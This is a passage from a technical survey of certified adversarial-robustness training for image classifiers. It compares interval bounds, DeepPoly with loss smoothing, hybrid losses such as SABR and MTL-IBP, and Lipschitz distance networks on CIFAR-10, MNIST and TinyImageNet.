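| 2/255 | 44.61 | 49.85 | 51.50 | 50.58 |
| 4/255 | 37.20 | 35.53 | 38.12 | 38.48 |
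| 6/255 | 31.21 | 28.96 | 30.97 | 33.10 |
| 8/255 | 29.05 | 24.63 | 26.98 | 30.30 |
| 16/255 | 21.74 | 15.58 | 17.93 | 22.13 |

Wong and Kolter's method beats IBP by almost seven points at 2/255 but loses to it at 6/255 and above. In this experiment, the paradox therefore appears only at large radii.

The last column shows a method that Lee and colleagues designed to be both tight and smooth. It works like CROWN-IBP but chooses the slopes of the lower lines with a single gradient step, which sets many of them to zero, making the loss smoother. It beats IBP at every radius, which suggests that a tighter bound can help at 8/255 if the loss is smooth enough. But its advantage at 8/255 is small. On a deeper network the method certified 31.56%, and Shi and colleagues later reached 34.97% with plain interval bounds, though on a different architecture.

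The same reversal occurs within a single method, CROWN-IBP. Its recommended training schedule gradually replaces the linear bound with the interval bound. Lee and colleagues report that, compared with keeping the linear bound throughout, this schedule raises certified accuracy from 26.66% to 33.06% at radius 8/255 but lowers it from 53.78% to 47.74% at 2/255.

De Bartolomeis and colleagues found that Wong and Kolter's polytope, the tightest relaxation they tested, did best on CIFAR-10 at 2/255 and against ℓ2 perturbations on both MNIST and CIFAR-10. They scored networks by natural error and error under AutoAttack, so the advantage went beyond ease of verification. However, they chose small ℓ2 radii because larger ones made certified training fail, so their results can't show whether tight relaxations suit the ℓ2 ball itself or only small radii.

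### Gaussian loss smoothing

If the shape of the loss is the obstacle, smoothing it should let tight relaxations show their advantage. Balauca and colleagues replace the loss $L$ at weights θ by its average over random changes to the weights:

$$L_\sigma(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{\eta \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2 I)}\big[L(\theta + \eta)\big].$$

The smoothed loss $L_\sigma$ is provably continuous and infinitely differentiable, even if the original loss $L$ has jumps, as long as $L$ doesn't grow too fast. If the weights are bounded, the slope of $L_\sigma$ is bounded too. Smoothing also makes local optima shallower, though the proof assumes a small σ.

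The smoothed loss is differentiable because its gradient can be written without differentiating $L$:

$$\nabla L_\sigma(\theta) = \frac{1}{\sigma^2}\, \mathbb{E}\big[\eta\, L(\theta + \eta)\big].$$

In the one-neuron example with σ = 0.1, the smoothed bound has a minimum of about 0.22 at $w \approx 0.17$ and rises again to the left of it. Gradient descent from $w = 0.5$ with small steps would stop there instead of crossing zero.

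The theorem doesn't guarantee that the smoothed loss has its minimum near the original loss's minimum. If σ is too small, bad local optima remain, and if it is too large, smoothing flattens the useful optima as well.

Computing the average exactly is impossible for a real network, so Balauca and colleagues use two approximations. Policy Gradients with Parameter-based Exploration (PGPE) needs only values of the loss. At each step it draws random weight changes $\eta_i$ and evaluates the loss at both $\theta + \eta_i$ and $\theta - \eta_i$. It then estimates the gradient, up to a constant, as

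$$\sum_i \eta_i \big(L(\theta + \eta_i) - L(\theta - \eta_i)\big)$$

and moves θ in the opposite direction. It uses the same loss values to adjust σ.

Since PGPE needs no derivatives, it also works with relaxations that can't be differentiated, such as α-CROWN, which optimises the slopes of the lower lines. But its gradient estimate only covers the directions it has sampled. With 256 loss evaluations per step, it samples 128 directions, while CNN3, the smallest convolutional network in the main comparison, has more than 5,000 weights.

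Randomized Gradient Smoothing (RGS) averages the ordinary gradients computed at several randomly changed copies of the weights. Each gradient covers all the weights, so two samples are enough in practice. But ordinary gradients contain no information about jumps. At $w = 0$ in the example, again with σ = 0.1, the smoothed bound has a slope of about −3.5, whereas the RGS estimate averages +0.5. The estimate has the wrong sign, so RGS would step across the jump. RGS need not follow the smoothed loss when the original loss is discontinuous, as Balauca and colleagues acknowledge, so their theorem does not explain the RGS results.

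### Smoothing at small and large radii

Balauca and colleagues verified all their networks with the same branch-and-bound verifier, so networks trained with loose bounds were not at a disadvantage in the final test. For CNN3 on CIFAR-10 at 2/255, training with ordinary gradients gave a certified accuracy of 37.69% with IBP and 36.72% with DeepPoly. Smoothing raised DeepPoly above that IBP result, to 38.95% with PGPE and 41.14% with RGS.

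At large radii, PGPE did not bring DeepPoly up to the certified accuracy of ordinary IBP. On MNIST at 0.3, it raised DeepPoly's certified accuracy from 66.69% to 74.28%, still below ordinary IBP's 77.23%. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, it lowered DeepPoly's from 22.97% to 22.19%, compared with 25.72% for ordinary IBP. When both relaxations used PGPE, DeepPoly was slightly ahead of IBP at both radii. But PGPE lowered IBP's certified accuracy, so this comparison is weak evidence of the best that either relaxation can do.

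RGS needs little enough compute to use on CNN5, a five-layer network with 166,000 to 281,000 weights on these two datasets. The table also includes the hybrid methods SABR and MTL-IBP.

| Training method (CNN5) | MNIST 0.1: certified (%) | MNIST 0.3: certified (%) | CIFAR-10 2/255: certified (%) | CIFAR-10 8/255: natural (%) | CIFAR-10 8/255: certified (%) | CIFAR-10 8/255: adversarial (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
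| IBP | 95.82 | 87.71 | 45.36 | 41.05 | 29.12 | 29.14 |
| SABR | 96.28 | 88.26 | 52.11 | 43.30 | 29.50 | 29.55 |
| MTL-IBP | 96.25 | 88.68 | 53.81 | 44.53 | 29.62 | 29.73 |
| DeepPoly, no smoothing | 95.95 | – | 53.16 | – | – | – |
| DeepPoly with RGS | 97.15 | 87.04 | 54.91 | 40.10 | 25.25 | 25.93 |
| DeepPoly with RGS, from IBP weights | – | 88.69 | – | 41.66 | 29.25 | 29.31 |

DeepPoly with RGS has the highest certified accuracy at both small radii. At 2/255, DeepPoly without smoothing is already 7.8 points ahead of IBP, and RGS adds another 1.75 points. At the large radii, DeepPoly with RGS falls behind IBP by 0.67 points on MNIST and 3.87 points on CIFAR-10.

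A wider version of CNN5 with 1.25 million weights certified 59.34% at 2/255 with DeepPoly and RGS, compared with 56.36% with MTL-IBP. It also outperformed the IBP-trained CNN7, which has about 14 times as many weights and certifies 55.99%. CNN7 trained with MTL-IBP is still better, certifying 63.24% in the comparison by Balauca and colleagues and 64.41% in CTBench.

Training CNN7 with DeepPoly takes too much compute. On CNN5 and CIFAR-10, a full IBP run takes one hour on a single GPU and MTL-IBP takes just over three. DeepPoly with RGS takes 2.2 GPU-hours per epoch, or about 350 for all 160 epochs. Using two samples only doubles the compute, so most of it goes to DeepPoly itself. PGPE would need an estimated 48 GPU-hours per epoch on the same network. In 2026, De Palma still described IBP as the method of choice for training, because it is easier to optimise.

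### Too little regularisation, or failed optimisation?

Balauca and colleagues suggest that DeepPoly regularises the network too little for proofs at large radii, which fits their conjecture about unstable neurons. If they are right, the DeepPoly network should resist attacks on many images that the verifier can't certify, as PGD-trained networks do.

In the CNN5 results at 8/255, the DeepPoly network trained from scratch is less robust than the IBP network, and proofs for it are not much harder to find. Its adversarial accuracy is 25.93% and its certified accuracy is 25.25%, so a perfect verifier could add at most 0.68 points, which would leave it well below IBP's 29.12%. Its natural accuracy is also about a point lower than IBP's, although weaker regularisation should have raised it. On MNIST at 0.3, natural accuracy is slightly higher than with IBP, but the gap between adversarial and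 certified accuracy is only 0.13 points.

The results of Lee and colleagues fit the regularisation explanation somewhat better. At 8/255, Wong and Kolter's method and IBP have almost the same accuracy under a PGD attack, 33.22% and 33.21%, but IBP's certified accuracy is two points higher. But they verified each method with its own bound, and branch and bound might have closed the gap.

Failed optimisation explains more of the evidence. It accounts for the hBox result and for the training losses reported by Lee and colleagues, which started lower for the tighter methods but finished higher. It also fits the run that started from IBP weights, where further training with DeepPoly and RGS raised certified accuracy at 8/255 from 29.12% to 29.25% and natural accuracy from 41.05% to 41.66%. The same method trained from scratch reached only 25.25% certified accuracy. So weights with much better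 certified accuracy exist, and training on the DeepPoly loss doesn't drive the network away from them.

This run is much weaker evidence that tight bounds improve on intervals at large radii. The gain of 0.13 points amounts to 13 test images, less than the variation Kaulen and colleagues found between random seeds. The network also trained longer than the IBP network, so a fair control would continue IBP training for the same number of epochs. The gain on MNIST at 0.3, from 87.71% to 88.69%, is larger but needs the same control.

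The run also does not completely rule out the regularisation explanation. IBP training may have given the network an easily certified structure that DeepPoly preserved but could not have produced. Comparing the final DeepPoly training losses of the two runs would help to decide between the two explanations. If the run from scratch ended with the higher loss, optimisation failed. If it ended with the lower loss but did worse on test images, the network needed more regularisation than DeepPoly provides.

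A tighter bound may also have little left to improve once a network has been trained with IBP. Mao, Müller and colleagues found that the intervals of an IBP-trained network at 8/255 were almost exact. DeepPoly can hardly improve such bounds and may even make them worse, as in the one-neuron example. To gain much at 8/255, training with DeepPoly would have to find quite different weights, for which intervals are loose but linear bounds are still tight enough. No experiment has yet shown that such weights exist for a network of this size.

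## Training losses that mix attacks with interval bounds

Interval bounds are easy to optimise but constrain the network more than robustness seems to require. Since 2022, most progress in certified training has come from hybrid losses, which loosen this constraint by combining the interval bounds with an attack. Each of these losses has a parameter that sets how close it is to plain IBP.

### SABR: intervals over a smaller box

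SABR, which Müller and colleagues introduced in 2023, applies IBP to a small part of the cube. An attack first finds an image $x_{\text{adv}}$ with a high loss. SABR then places a box of half-width λε around it, with λ between 0 and 1. To keep the box inside the cube, it limits each coordinate of the centre to a smaller range:

$$c = \text{clip}\big(x_{\text{adv}},\; x - (1-\lambda)\epsilon,\; x + (1-\lambda)\epsilon\big).$$

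Write $\underline{z}_i(c, r)$ for the IBP lower bound on the score difference $z_i$ over the cube of half-width $r$ around $c$. The loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SABR}} = \log\Big(1 + \sum_{i \ne y} e^{-\underline{z}_i(c,\, \lambda\epsilon)}\Big).$$

With λ = 1, the box must be centred at $x$, and SABR is plain IBP. With λ = 0, the box shrinks to the attacked image, and SABR is adversarial training. For λ between 0 and 1, the box contains the attacked image and lies inside the cube, so the SABR loss is at least the loss on the attacked image and at most the IBP loss.

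The earlier two-neuron network shows the effect of λ. At a radius of 0.2, the true minimum of its score difference is 0.1, but the interval bound is −0.3. An attack finds the minimum at the image (0.5, 0), and the SABR bound is then $0.1 - 0.4\lambda$. With λ = 0.1 the bound is 0.06, so the loss puts little pressure on this robust network to change. With λ = 0.7 the bound is −0.18, and training pushes the network towards tighter intervals.

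On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, SABR also multiplies both ends of every ReLU's interval by 0.8. Over six ReLU layers, this alone narrows the final interval to roughly a quarter of the width it would otherwise have.

### TAPS and STAPS: intervals first, then an attack

TAPS splits the network itself. IBP computes a box $[l, u]$ for the outputs of the first part, and an attack then searches this box for the values $v$ that do worst in the second part, $g$. TAPS runs a separate attack for each rival class $i$. If the attack ends at $v_i$, the estimated score difference is

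$$\hat{z}_i = g(v_i)_y - g(v_i)_i ,$$

and the loss is the usual cross-entropy of these estimates. The interval box is too large because it contains values that no allowed image produces. The attack may miss the worst point in that box. The two errors have opposite signs, so they partly cancel. Assigning more layers to the attack weakens the interval regularisation.

TAPS can only remove errors that arise after the split. In the two-neuron network, the intervals for the two hidden neurons already allow the impossible combination that causes the error. An attack on the last layer would find that combination and return −0.3, the same as IBP.

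STAPS applies TAPS to SABR's small box, so it has one parameter from each method. The separate attacks make these methods slow to train. On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, Mao and colleagues needed about nine times as long to train with TAPS as with IBP.

### The convex combinations

De Palma and colleagues proposed a simpler family of losses, which interpolate between the attack and the interval bound using a weight α between 0 and 1. CC-IBP averages the score differences before computing the loss:

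$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{CC}} = \log\Big(1 + \sum_{i \ne y} e^{-[(1-\alpha)\, z_i(x_{\text{adv}}) + \alpha\, \underline{z}_i]}\Big).$$

MTL-IBP averages the two losses, and Exp-IBP takes their weighted geometric mean. With $\mathcal{L}_{\text{adv}}$ for the loss on the attacked image,

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{MTL}} = (1-\alpha)\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{adv}} + \alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{ver}}, \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{Exp}} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{adv}}^{\,1-\alpha}\; \mathcal{L}_{\text{ver}}^{\,\alpha}.$$

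MTL-IBP, CC-IBP and Exp-IBP all reduce to adversarial training at α = 0 and to IBP at α = 1, but very loose bounds increase them by different amounts. For example, with two classes, an attack loss of 0.3, an interval loss of 20 and α = 0.01, MTL-IBP is 0.50, CC-IBP is 0.36 and Exp-IBP is 0.31. For the same α, MTL-IBP is never below the other two, so values of α are not comparable between the losses.

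The choice among MTL-IBP, CC-IBP and Exp-IBP seems to matter little. Kaulen and colleagues compared them on CIFAR-10 using incomplete verifiers. At 2/255, MTL-IBP was best for high certified accuracy and CC-IBP for high natural accuracy, with Exp-IBP slightly behind. At 8/255, all three performed about the same, with a small advantage for MTL-IBP. Researchers have also used Exp-IBP to defend against attacks alone.

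The older practice of training IBP on a mix of the interval loss and the ordinary loss, with weight κ on the latter, is a special case of MTL-IBP in which the attack takes zero steps and α = 1 − κ. The unperturbed image is also in the cube, so its loss, like the attack's, is a lower bound on the worst-case loss.

### Why the loss is no longer a bound

If the attack finds the true worst case, MTL-IBP and SABR (without the shrinking at the ReLUs) still give upper bounds on the worst-case loss. They can fail when the attack misses it. Writing $\mathcal{L}^*$ for the true worst-case loss, the MTL-IBP loss is too low whenever

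$$(1-\alpha)\,(\mathcal{L}^* - \mathcal{L}_{\text{adv}}) > \alpha\,(\mathcal{L}_{\text{ver}} - \mathcal{L}^*).$$

Suppose the attack on the two-neuron network at radius 0.2 stops halfway, at (0.5, 0.1), where the score difference is 0.3. The attack loss is then 0.554, the true worst-case loss 0.644 and the interval loss 0.854. MTL-IBP with α = 0.01 gives 0.557, which is below the worst case. Its loss is an upper bound here only if α is at least 0.30. SABR with λ = 0.1 gives a bound of 0.22 on the score difference, but the true minimum is 0.1.

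A misleading training loss can produce a network that is vulnerable or hard to verify, so the verifier certifies fewer images. A sound verifier still won't certify an image that has an adversarial example within the radius, because it doesn't use the training loss.

A low hybrid loss, however, does not guarantee that an image is certified, whereas a plain IBP training loss below log 2 on an image means that the image is certified at the training radius. Researchers who train with a hybrid loss therefore have to run a verifier to find out how robust the network is. Mao and colleagues note that MTL-IBP provides no metric for choosing among the networks saved during training, so they average the weights over training steps instead.

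### What the hybrid losses gain

The table gives the results of Mao and colleagues for CNN7 on CIFAR-10. The first four columns of numbers come from one tuned run per method, and the last column gives the mean and standard deviation over three random seeds.

| Training method | 2/255: natural (%) | 2/255: certified (%) | 8/255: natural (%) | 8/255: certified (%) | 8/255: certified, three seeds (%) |
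|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | 67.49 | 55.99 | 48.51 | 35.28 | 34.99 ± 0.28 |
| CROWN-IBP | 67.60 | 57.11 | 48.25 | 32.59 | 32.49 ± 0.18 |
| SABR | 77.86 | 63.61 | 52.71 | 35.34 | 34.97 ± 0.62 |
| TAPS | 74.44 | 61.27 | 49.96 | 35.25 | 34.89 ± 0.40 |
| STAPS | 77.05 | 64.21 | 51.49 | 35.11 | 35.32 ± 0.25 |
| MTL-IBP | 78.82 | 64.41 | 54.28 | 35.41 | 35.23 ± 0.18 |

At 2/255, MTL-IBP improves on IBP by more than eight points in certified accuracy and more than eleven in natural accuracy. On TinyImageNet at 1/255, it raises certified accuracy from 19.82% to 27.73% and natural accuracy from 26.77% to 35.97%.

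At 8/255, the certified accuracies of IBP and the four hybrid methods are too close to rank. MTL-IBP leads IBP by 0.13 points in the single runs and 0.24 points in the averages, both less than IBP's standard deviation. STAPS is last among the hybrids in the single runs but first in the averages.

Natural accuracy at 8/255 rises from 48.51% with IBP to 54.28% with MTL-IBP, and the gain is also about five points when averaged over three seeds. But most of the additional correct classifications are not robust at 8/255. The MTL-IBP network withstands the attacks on 36.02% of the images, so even a perfect verifier could add at most 0.6 points to its certified accuracy.

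Tuning the baseline better also removed much of the apparent progress. In the original publications, MTL-IBP led IBP by 0.47 points at 8/255. On MNIST at 0.3, the best hybrid led IBP by 0.52 points in the literature but by only 0.15 points in CTBench.

### Why the interval term needs more weight at large radii

The tuned settings for SABR and MTL-IBP on CIFAR-10 were much closer to plain IBP at 8/255 than at 2/255. The table adds the settings that Mao and colleagues selected for TAPS and STAPS, and for MNIST.

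| Parameter | MNIST 0.1 | MNIST 0.3 | CIFAR-10 2/255 | CIFAR-10 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SABR: box radius as a share of the training radius (λ) | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.7 |
| STAPS: the same share | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| TAPS: ReLU layers left to the attack | 3 | 1 | 5 | 1 |
| MTL-IBP: weight on the interval loss (α) | 0.02 | 0.5 | 0.01 | 0.5 |

The same shift appears in every row. SABR's networks for 2/255 were trained at a radius of 3/255 with a box half-width of 0.3/255. For 8/255, the half-width was 5.6/255, almost nineteen times as large, although the test radius was only four times as large.

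The table partly reflects earlier researchers' choices. Mao and colleagues tried MTL-IBP weights from 0.01 to 0.05 at the small radii and from 0.4 to 0.6 at the large ones. For TAPS, they kept the published number of layers.

The search by Kaulen and colleagues is better evidence because it allowed α and λ the same range, 0.001 to 0.5, at both radii. In the sample configurations they list for MTL-IBP, α was 0.001 or 0.002 at 2/255 and between 0.216 and 0.5 at 8/255. For SABR, λ was between 0.012 and 0.029 at 2/255 and between 0.305 and 0.5 at 8/255.

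The gradients of MTL-IBP suggest an explanation. With two classes, raising a score difference by one small unit lowers the cross-entropy by $p$ units, where $p$ is the probability that the network gives to the wrong class. For an interval bound far below zero, $p$ is close to 1. Raising that bound by one unit therefore lowers the MTL-IBP loss by about α. If the same change to the weights reduces the score difference on the attacked image by δ, it raises the loss by about $(1-\alpha)\,p\,\delta$, with $p$ now measured at the attacked image. Training accepts the change if

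$$\delta < \frac{\alpha}{(1-\alpha)\,p}.$$

With $p = 0.3$, the limit is about 0.03 at α = 0.01 and 3.3 at α = 0.5. So α sets how much performance on attacked images the network may lose in exchange for tighter bounds.

At a radius of 2/255, branch and bound can remove most of the looseness that training leaves in the bounds. A small weight on the interval-bound loss is therefore enough, and a larger one would reduce accuracy for tightness that the verifier doesn't need. At larger radii, the verifier has more looseness to remove, so training has to give up more accuracy to keep the network's robustness provable.

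Experiments that vary only the weight support part of this account. Mao and colleagues found that weakening the interval term at 2/255 raises both natural and certified accuracy at first, but past some point certified accuracy collapses while natural accuracy keeps rising. Melis and colleagues found the same pattern with a related loss on TinyImageNet. If the account is right, the collapse should begin at a higher α when the radius is larger, which would explain the tuned values. A direct test would sweep α at several radii and record adversarial and certified accuracy. It would also show whether weakening the interval term at 8/255 makes the network vulnerable to attack or only makes its robustness impossible to prove.

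The attack seems to matter less at large radii. Mao and colleagues used a single-step attack for MTL-IBP at 8/255 and report that more steps lowered certified accuracy. In the search by Kaulen and colleagues, the MTL-IBP configuration with the highest certified accuracy at 8/255 used ten steps, and its result was within half a point of Mao and colleagues' result.

### Training at a different radius

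Like IBP, hybrid methods can train at a larger radius than the test radius. This strengthens the regularisation but also leaves a margin for unfamiliar images. Suppose no neuron is unstable and IBP can only just certify an image at 1.5 times the test radius. At the test radius, the lower bound on the score difference is then a third of the difference on the unperturbed image. A similar test image can have a somewhat smaller score difference and still be certified.

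Mao and colleagues trained every MNIST network intended for radius 0.1 at radius 0.2. For CIFAR-10 at 2/255, they tried training at 1, 1.25 and 1.5 times the target radius. SABR and STAPS did best at 1.5 times, and the other methods did best at the target radius itself. For 8/255, they did not try training at a larger radius.

Kaulen and colleagues allowed training radii up to twice the test radius at both test radii. At 8/255, the configurations with the highest certified accuracy trained at 1.68 times the test radius for CROWN-IBP, 1.47 for IBP, 1.10 for MTL-IBP and 1.00 for SABR. So a larger training radius is not always better, and its effect depends on the other settings. In SABR, the half-width of the box is λ times the training radius. Two of the listed SABR configurations at 8/255 had boxes of nearly the same half-width, about 4/255. One trained at 1.48 times the test radius and certified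 31.55% of images, with a natural accuracy of 58.12%. The other trained at the test radius and certified 34.96%, with a natural accuracy of 54.93%. Their attack settings also differed, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the training radius.

Some methods enlarge only the region that the attack may search. For MTL-IBP at 2/255, Mao and colleagues let the attack change each value by up to 4/255. The attack loss is then not a lower bound on the worst-case loss at 2/255, but it trains the network to resist stronger attacks without widening the intervals. Kaulen and colleagues also enlarged the attack region at 2/255, by factors of about 1.9 to 2.3. At 8/255, the listed MTL-IBP configurations all used a factor of 1.

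### A separate radius for each image

Using one training radius for every image doesn't account for how much harder some are to certify. Mao and colleagues took six networks, each trained with a different certified training method, and counted how many of them certified each CIFAR-10 test image at 8/255. All six certified 2,268 of the 10,000 images, and none certified 5,206. If the networks had failed independently, the expected numbers would have been 18 and 766. So the methods mostly succeed and fail on the same images, and training at the full radius may waste effort on images that no current method can certify.

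Nurlanov, Schmidt and Bernard (2023), in *Adaptive Certified Training*, give each image its own radius. Their method, ACERT, uses no attack, but like the hybrid losses it relaxes the demand for tight intervals over the whole cube. For an image that the network classifies correctly, let $\epsilon(x)$ be the largest radius, up to a limit $\epsilon_{\max}$, that IBP can certify. Below the limit, it satisfies

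$$\min_{i \ne y}\, \underline{z}_i(x, \epsilon(x)) = 0 .$$

The lower bounds fall as the radius grows, so a standard root-finding algorithm can find this point, usually in two to four iterations. For a misclassified image, the radius is zero. ACERT then minimises a mix of the interval loss at $\epsilon(x)$ and the ordinary loss.

At that radius the closest rival has a bound of exactly zero, so the loss on the image is at least log 2 and training always has something to improve. Raising the bound there also raises the radius. If $\underline{z}$ is the bound for the closest rival, the implicit function theorem gives

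$$\nabla_\theta\, \epsilon(x) = \frac{\nabla_\theta\, \underline{z}}{|\partial \underline{z} / \partial \epsilon|},$$

with both derivatives taken at $\epsilon(x)$. A gradient step that raises the bound is therefore also a step towards a larger certified radius. A misclassified image contributes only its ordinary loss, so the network learns to classify it before it has to become robust there.

Nurlanov and colleagues scored networks by their average certified radius as a share of $\epsilon_{\max}$. On CIFAR-10, at a natural accuracy of 75%, ACERT scored 18%, while the IBP method of Shi and colleagues, with a tuned weight on the ordinary loss, scored 9%. On TinyImageNet, at a natural accuracy of 38%, the scores were 14% and 7%.

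These gains are large, but they do not show progress at large radii. If $\epsilon_{\max}$ was 8.8/255, as in Nurlanov and colleagues' CIFAR-10 ablation, an average of 18% of it is only about 1.6/255, so at most a fifth of the images could be certified at 8/255. The IBP network of Mao and colleagues certifies over a third, though at a much lower natural accuracy. Nurlanov and colleagues also used IBP as the verifier for every method, which puts SABR at a disadvantage because its networks often need branch and bound.

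### Comparing whole trade-offs

All these parameters trade natural accuracy against certified accuracy, so comparing one network per method can mislead. Kaulen and colleagues compared Pareto fronts instead. A network is on the front if no other network is better on one of the two accuracies without being worse on the other.

For each method and benchmark, they ran an automated search three times, with 100 trials per run. Each trial trained a network and measured its natural accuracy and its certified accuracy under fast, incomplete verifiers. The search then chose the next settings using a statistical model of the results so far. Finally, they verified the best networks with branch and bound, allowing up to 1,000 seconds per image. At 8/255, scores from the fast verifiers ranked the MTL-IBP networks almost exactly as branch and bound did (rank correlation 0.98). At 2/255, the correlation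 for MTL-IBP was only 0.33, so the search may have missed good networks.

The combined front consists only of SABR and MTL-IBP networks at 2/255, but includes networks from all four methods at 8/255. For each method, the table gives natural accuracy, then certified accuracy, for three of the networks that Kaulen and colleagues list at 8/255.

| Method | Highest natural accuracy (%) | Middle of the front (%) | Highest certified accuracy (%) |
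|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | 62.20 / 28.33 | 56.87 / 32.83 | 50.98 / 35.35 |
| CROWN-IBP | 61.43 / 28.72 | 55.11 / 33.77 | 49.73 / 34.78 |
| SABR | 59.12 / 28.68 | 58.12 / 31.55 | 54.93 / 34.96 |
| MTL-IBP | 58.82 / 32.55 | 55.03 / 34.72 | 51.87 / 35.74 |

IBP and CROWN-IBP do best where natural accuracy is high, while SABR and MTL-IBP do best where certified accuracy is high. Kaulen and colleagues call the differences modest across the whole range, which supports their view that progress at larger radii has stalled.

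Kaulen and colleagues also found a smaller gain in natural accuracy at 8/255, the one clear advantage the hybrids had shown at that radius. One retuned IBP network reaches 52.59% natural and 35.09% certified accuracy, and a comparable MTL-IBP network reaches 54.18% and 35.27%. The gap in natural accuracy is 1.6 points, compared with 5.8 in CTBench. A likely reason is the weight on the ordinary loss. Mao and colleagues tried weights only up to 0.3 and selected zero for IBP at 8/255, whereas Kaulen and colleagues allowed any weight and found that larger ones helped. If this explains the smaller gap, the ordinary loss on unperturbed images can provide much of the attack term's benefit at 8/255.

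The same seems to hold on MNIST at radius 0.3. Retuned IBP certified 94.00% of images, more than retuned SABR or MTL-IBP and slightly more than any method in CTBench.

The search allowed λ only up to 0.5, which is a weakness for SABR at 8/255 because the SABR network with the highest certified accuracy used exactly that value. Mao and colleagues chose 0.7 and reached 35.34% certified accuracy, compared with 34.96% for the best network in the search. The limit probably matters less for MTL-IBP, because Mao and colleagues also tried a weight of 0.6 and preferred 0.5.

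Both studies tuned their settings on the test images, and choosing the best of many trials partly selects for luck. Kaulen and colleagues conclude from their runs with held-out images that previous evaluations substantially overestimated performance. The bias may favour newer methods, which have more settings to tune. The methods differ by a few tenths of a point at 8/255, so the bias could easily determine their order.

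### Distilling from an adversarially trained teacher

Melis and colleagues changed the attack term instead of its weight. Their method, AD-CERT, uses distillation, in which a student network learns to match the output probabilities of a teacher. The teacher is an adversarially trained CNN7. The student has the same architecture and minimises

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{AD-CERT}} = (1-\alpha)\,\text{KL}\big(P_t(x)\,\|\,P_s(x_{\text{adv}})\big) + \alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{ver}}(x, y).$$

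Here $P_t(x)$ is the teacher's probability distribution on the unperturbed image, and $P_s(x_{\text{adv}})$ is the student's distribution on an image attacked to fool the student. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far the second distribution is from the first. The interval term is the same as in MTL-IBP.

Up to a constant, the first term is adversarial training with the teacher's probabilities as labels. Its gradient with respect to each of the student's scores is the student's probability minus the teacher's. Training with ordinary labels always rewards a larger score difference, however large it already is. With the teacher's probabilities, the best difference between classes $i$ and $j$ is finite:

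$$\log \frac{P_t(x)_i}{P_t(x)_j}.$$

If the teacher gives the correct class a probability of 60% and a rival class 30%, the target difference is log 2, or about 0.69. Melis and colleagues suggest that this makes the loss smoother and easier to combine with interval bounds. The distillation term is not a lower bound on the worst-case loss, so AD-CERT is further from a sound bound than MTL-IBP.

On CIFAR-10, AD-CERT certified 65.08% of images at 2/255 and 35.84% at 8/255, with natural accuracies of 79.21% and 53.69%. Its certified accuracies are 0.67 and 0.43 points higher than those of MTL-IBP in CTBench, though its natural accuracy at 8/255 is slightly lower. The gain at 8/255 is smaller than it looks, because Melis and colleagues report 35.60% in a second AD-CERT experiment at that radius, and the retuned MTL-IBP of Kaulen and colleagues reached 35.74%. On TinyImageNet, retuned MTL-IBP certified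 30.67% of images, compared with 28.19% for AD-CERT.

De Palma's CC-DIST also learns from an adversarially trained teacher, but it matches the teacher's internal features and combines this with CC-IBP. Its published certified accuracies are 64.60% at 2/255 and 35.52% at 8/255. The corresponding natural accuracies, 81.55% and 55.13%, are higher than AD-CERT's. When Melis and colleagues trained both methods with the same teacher and settings, AD-CERT's certified accuracy was 5.4 points higher at 2/255 and about one point higher at 8/255. However, they had tuned those settings for AD-CERT, and CC-DIST fell well short of its published result at 2/255.

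A good teacher helps less at the large radius. The AD-CERT student's natural accuracy is 9.46 points below its teacher's at 2/255 and 19.86 points below at 8/255.

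## Networks without unstable ReLUs, and what the data allow

If unstable ReLUs are the main obstacle at large radii, a network whose certificate never relaxes a ReLU should lose less accuracy as the radius grows. Lipschitz networks can be used to test this. Their design limits how fast the scores can change with the input, so one forward pass gives both a prediction and a radius within which that prediction cannot change.

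A function is 1-Lipschitz for a given norm if its output never moves further than its input, with both distances measured in that norm. The choice of norm determines which attacks the certificate covers.

### Distance neurons

An ℓ∞-distance network has no weighted sums and no ReLUs. A neuron with parameters $w$ and $b$ outputs the distance from its input to $w$, plus a constant:

$$y = \|x - w\|_\infty + b = \max_i |x_i - w_i| + b.$$

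If every input changes by at most ε, the triangle inequality limits the change in this distance to ε. Each layer's outputs therefore lie in a box of half-width ε, which becomes the next layer's input box. The width doesn't grow with depth, even if one treats the neurons as independent. By contrast, the hidden layers of a CNN7 with default initialisation multiply interval widths by about 150,000.

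The neuron still has kinks, where an absolute value changes slope or the maximum switches from one coordinate to another. But the bound holds on both sides of every kink, so the verifier has no cases to split.

Each class score changes by at most ε, so the top class's lead over any other class shrinks by at most 2ε. The prediction is therefore certified if the margin, the gap between the two highest scores, is larger than 2ε. At ε = 8/255, the margin must exceed about 0.063.

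One such neuron can also compute the maximum of its inputs, $\max_i x_i$, if $b$ and every $w_i$ equal $-c$ for a large enough $c$. No relaxation that treats neurons one at a time is exact on every box for a ReLU network that computes this function.

Keeping the ReLUs and restricting the weights can severely limit the certified radius, as Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2022) proved in *Rethinking Lipschitz Neural Networks and Certified Robustness*. For a layer to be 1-Lipschitz in ℓ∞, the absolute weights into each neuron must sum to at most 1. Suppose a classifier must detect whether any of $d$ binary inputs is on. A linear neuron has to divide its weight among all $d$ inputs, so at least one input raises the output by at most $1/d$ when it switches on, and the certified radius is at most $1/(2d)$. Taking the maximum of the inputs instead raises the output by 1, which gives a radius of 1/2.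 Their theorem extends the $1/(2d)$ limit to weight-restricted networks of any depth, with any 1-Lipschitz activation that acts on each neuron separately.

GroupSort, an earlier remedy, sorts the values of a layer's neurons within small groups, in practice pairs. Zhang and colleagues proved that networks that sort in pairs must be very deep to represent all Boolean functions. Shallow ones certified 79.0% of MNIST images at a radius of 0.1 but only 2.0% at 0.3.

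### SortNet

SortNet combines sorting with distance neurons. Each neuron adds its own biases to the inputs, applies an activation σ, sorts the results from largest to smallest and takes a weighted sum:

$$y = w^\top \text{sort}\big(\sigma(x + b)\big), \qquad \sum_i |w_i| \le 1.$$

No step in the neuron enlarges a perturbation. Adding a bias leaves it unchanged, and σ is 1-Lipschitz. If every value moves by at most ε, so does the $k$-th largest, and since the weights add up to at most 1, the weighted sum also moves by at most ε. When σ is the absolute value and all the weight is on the largest entry, the neuron is a distance neuron.

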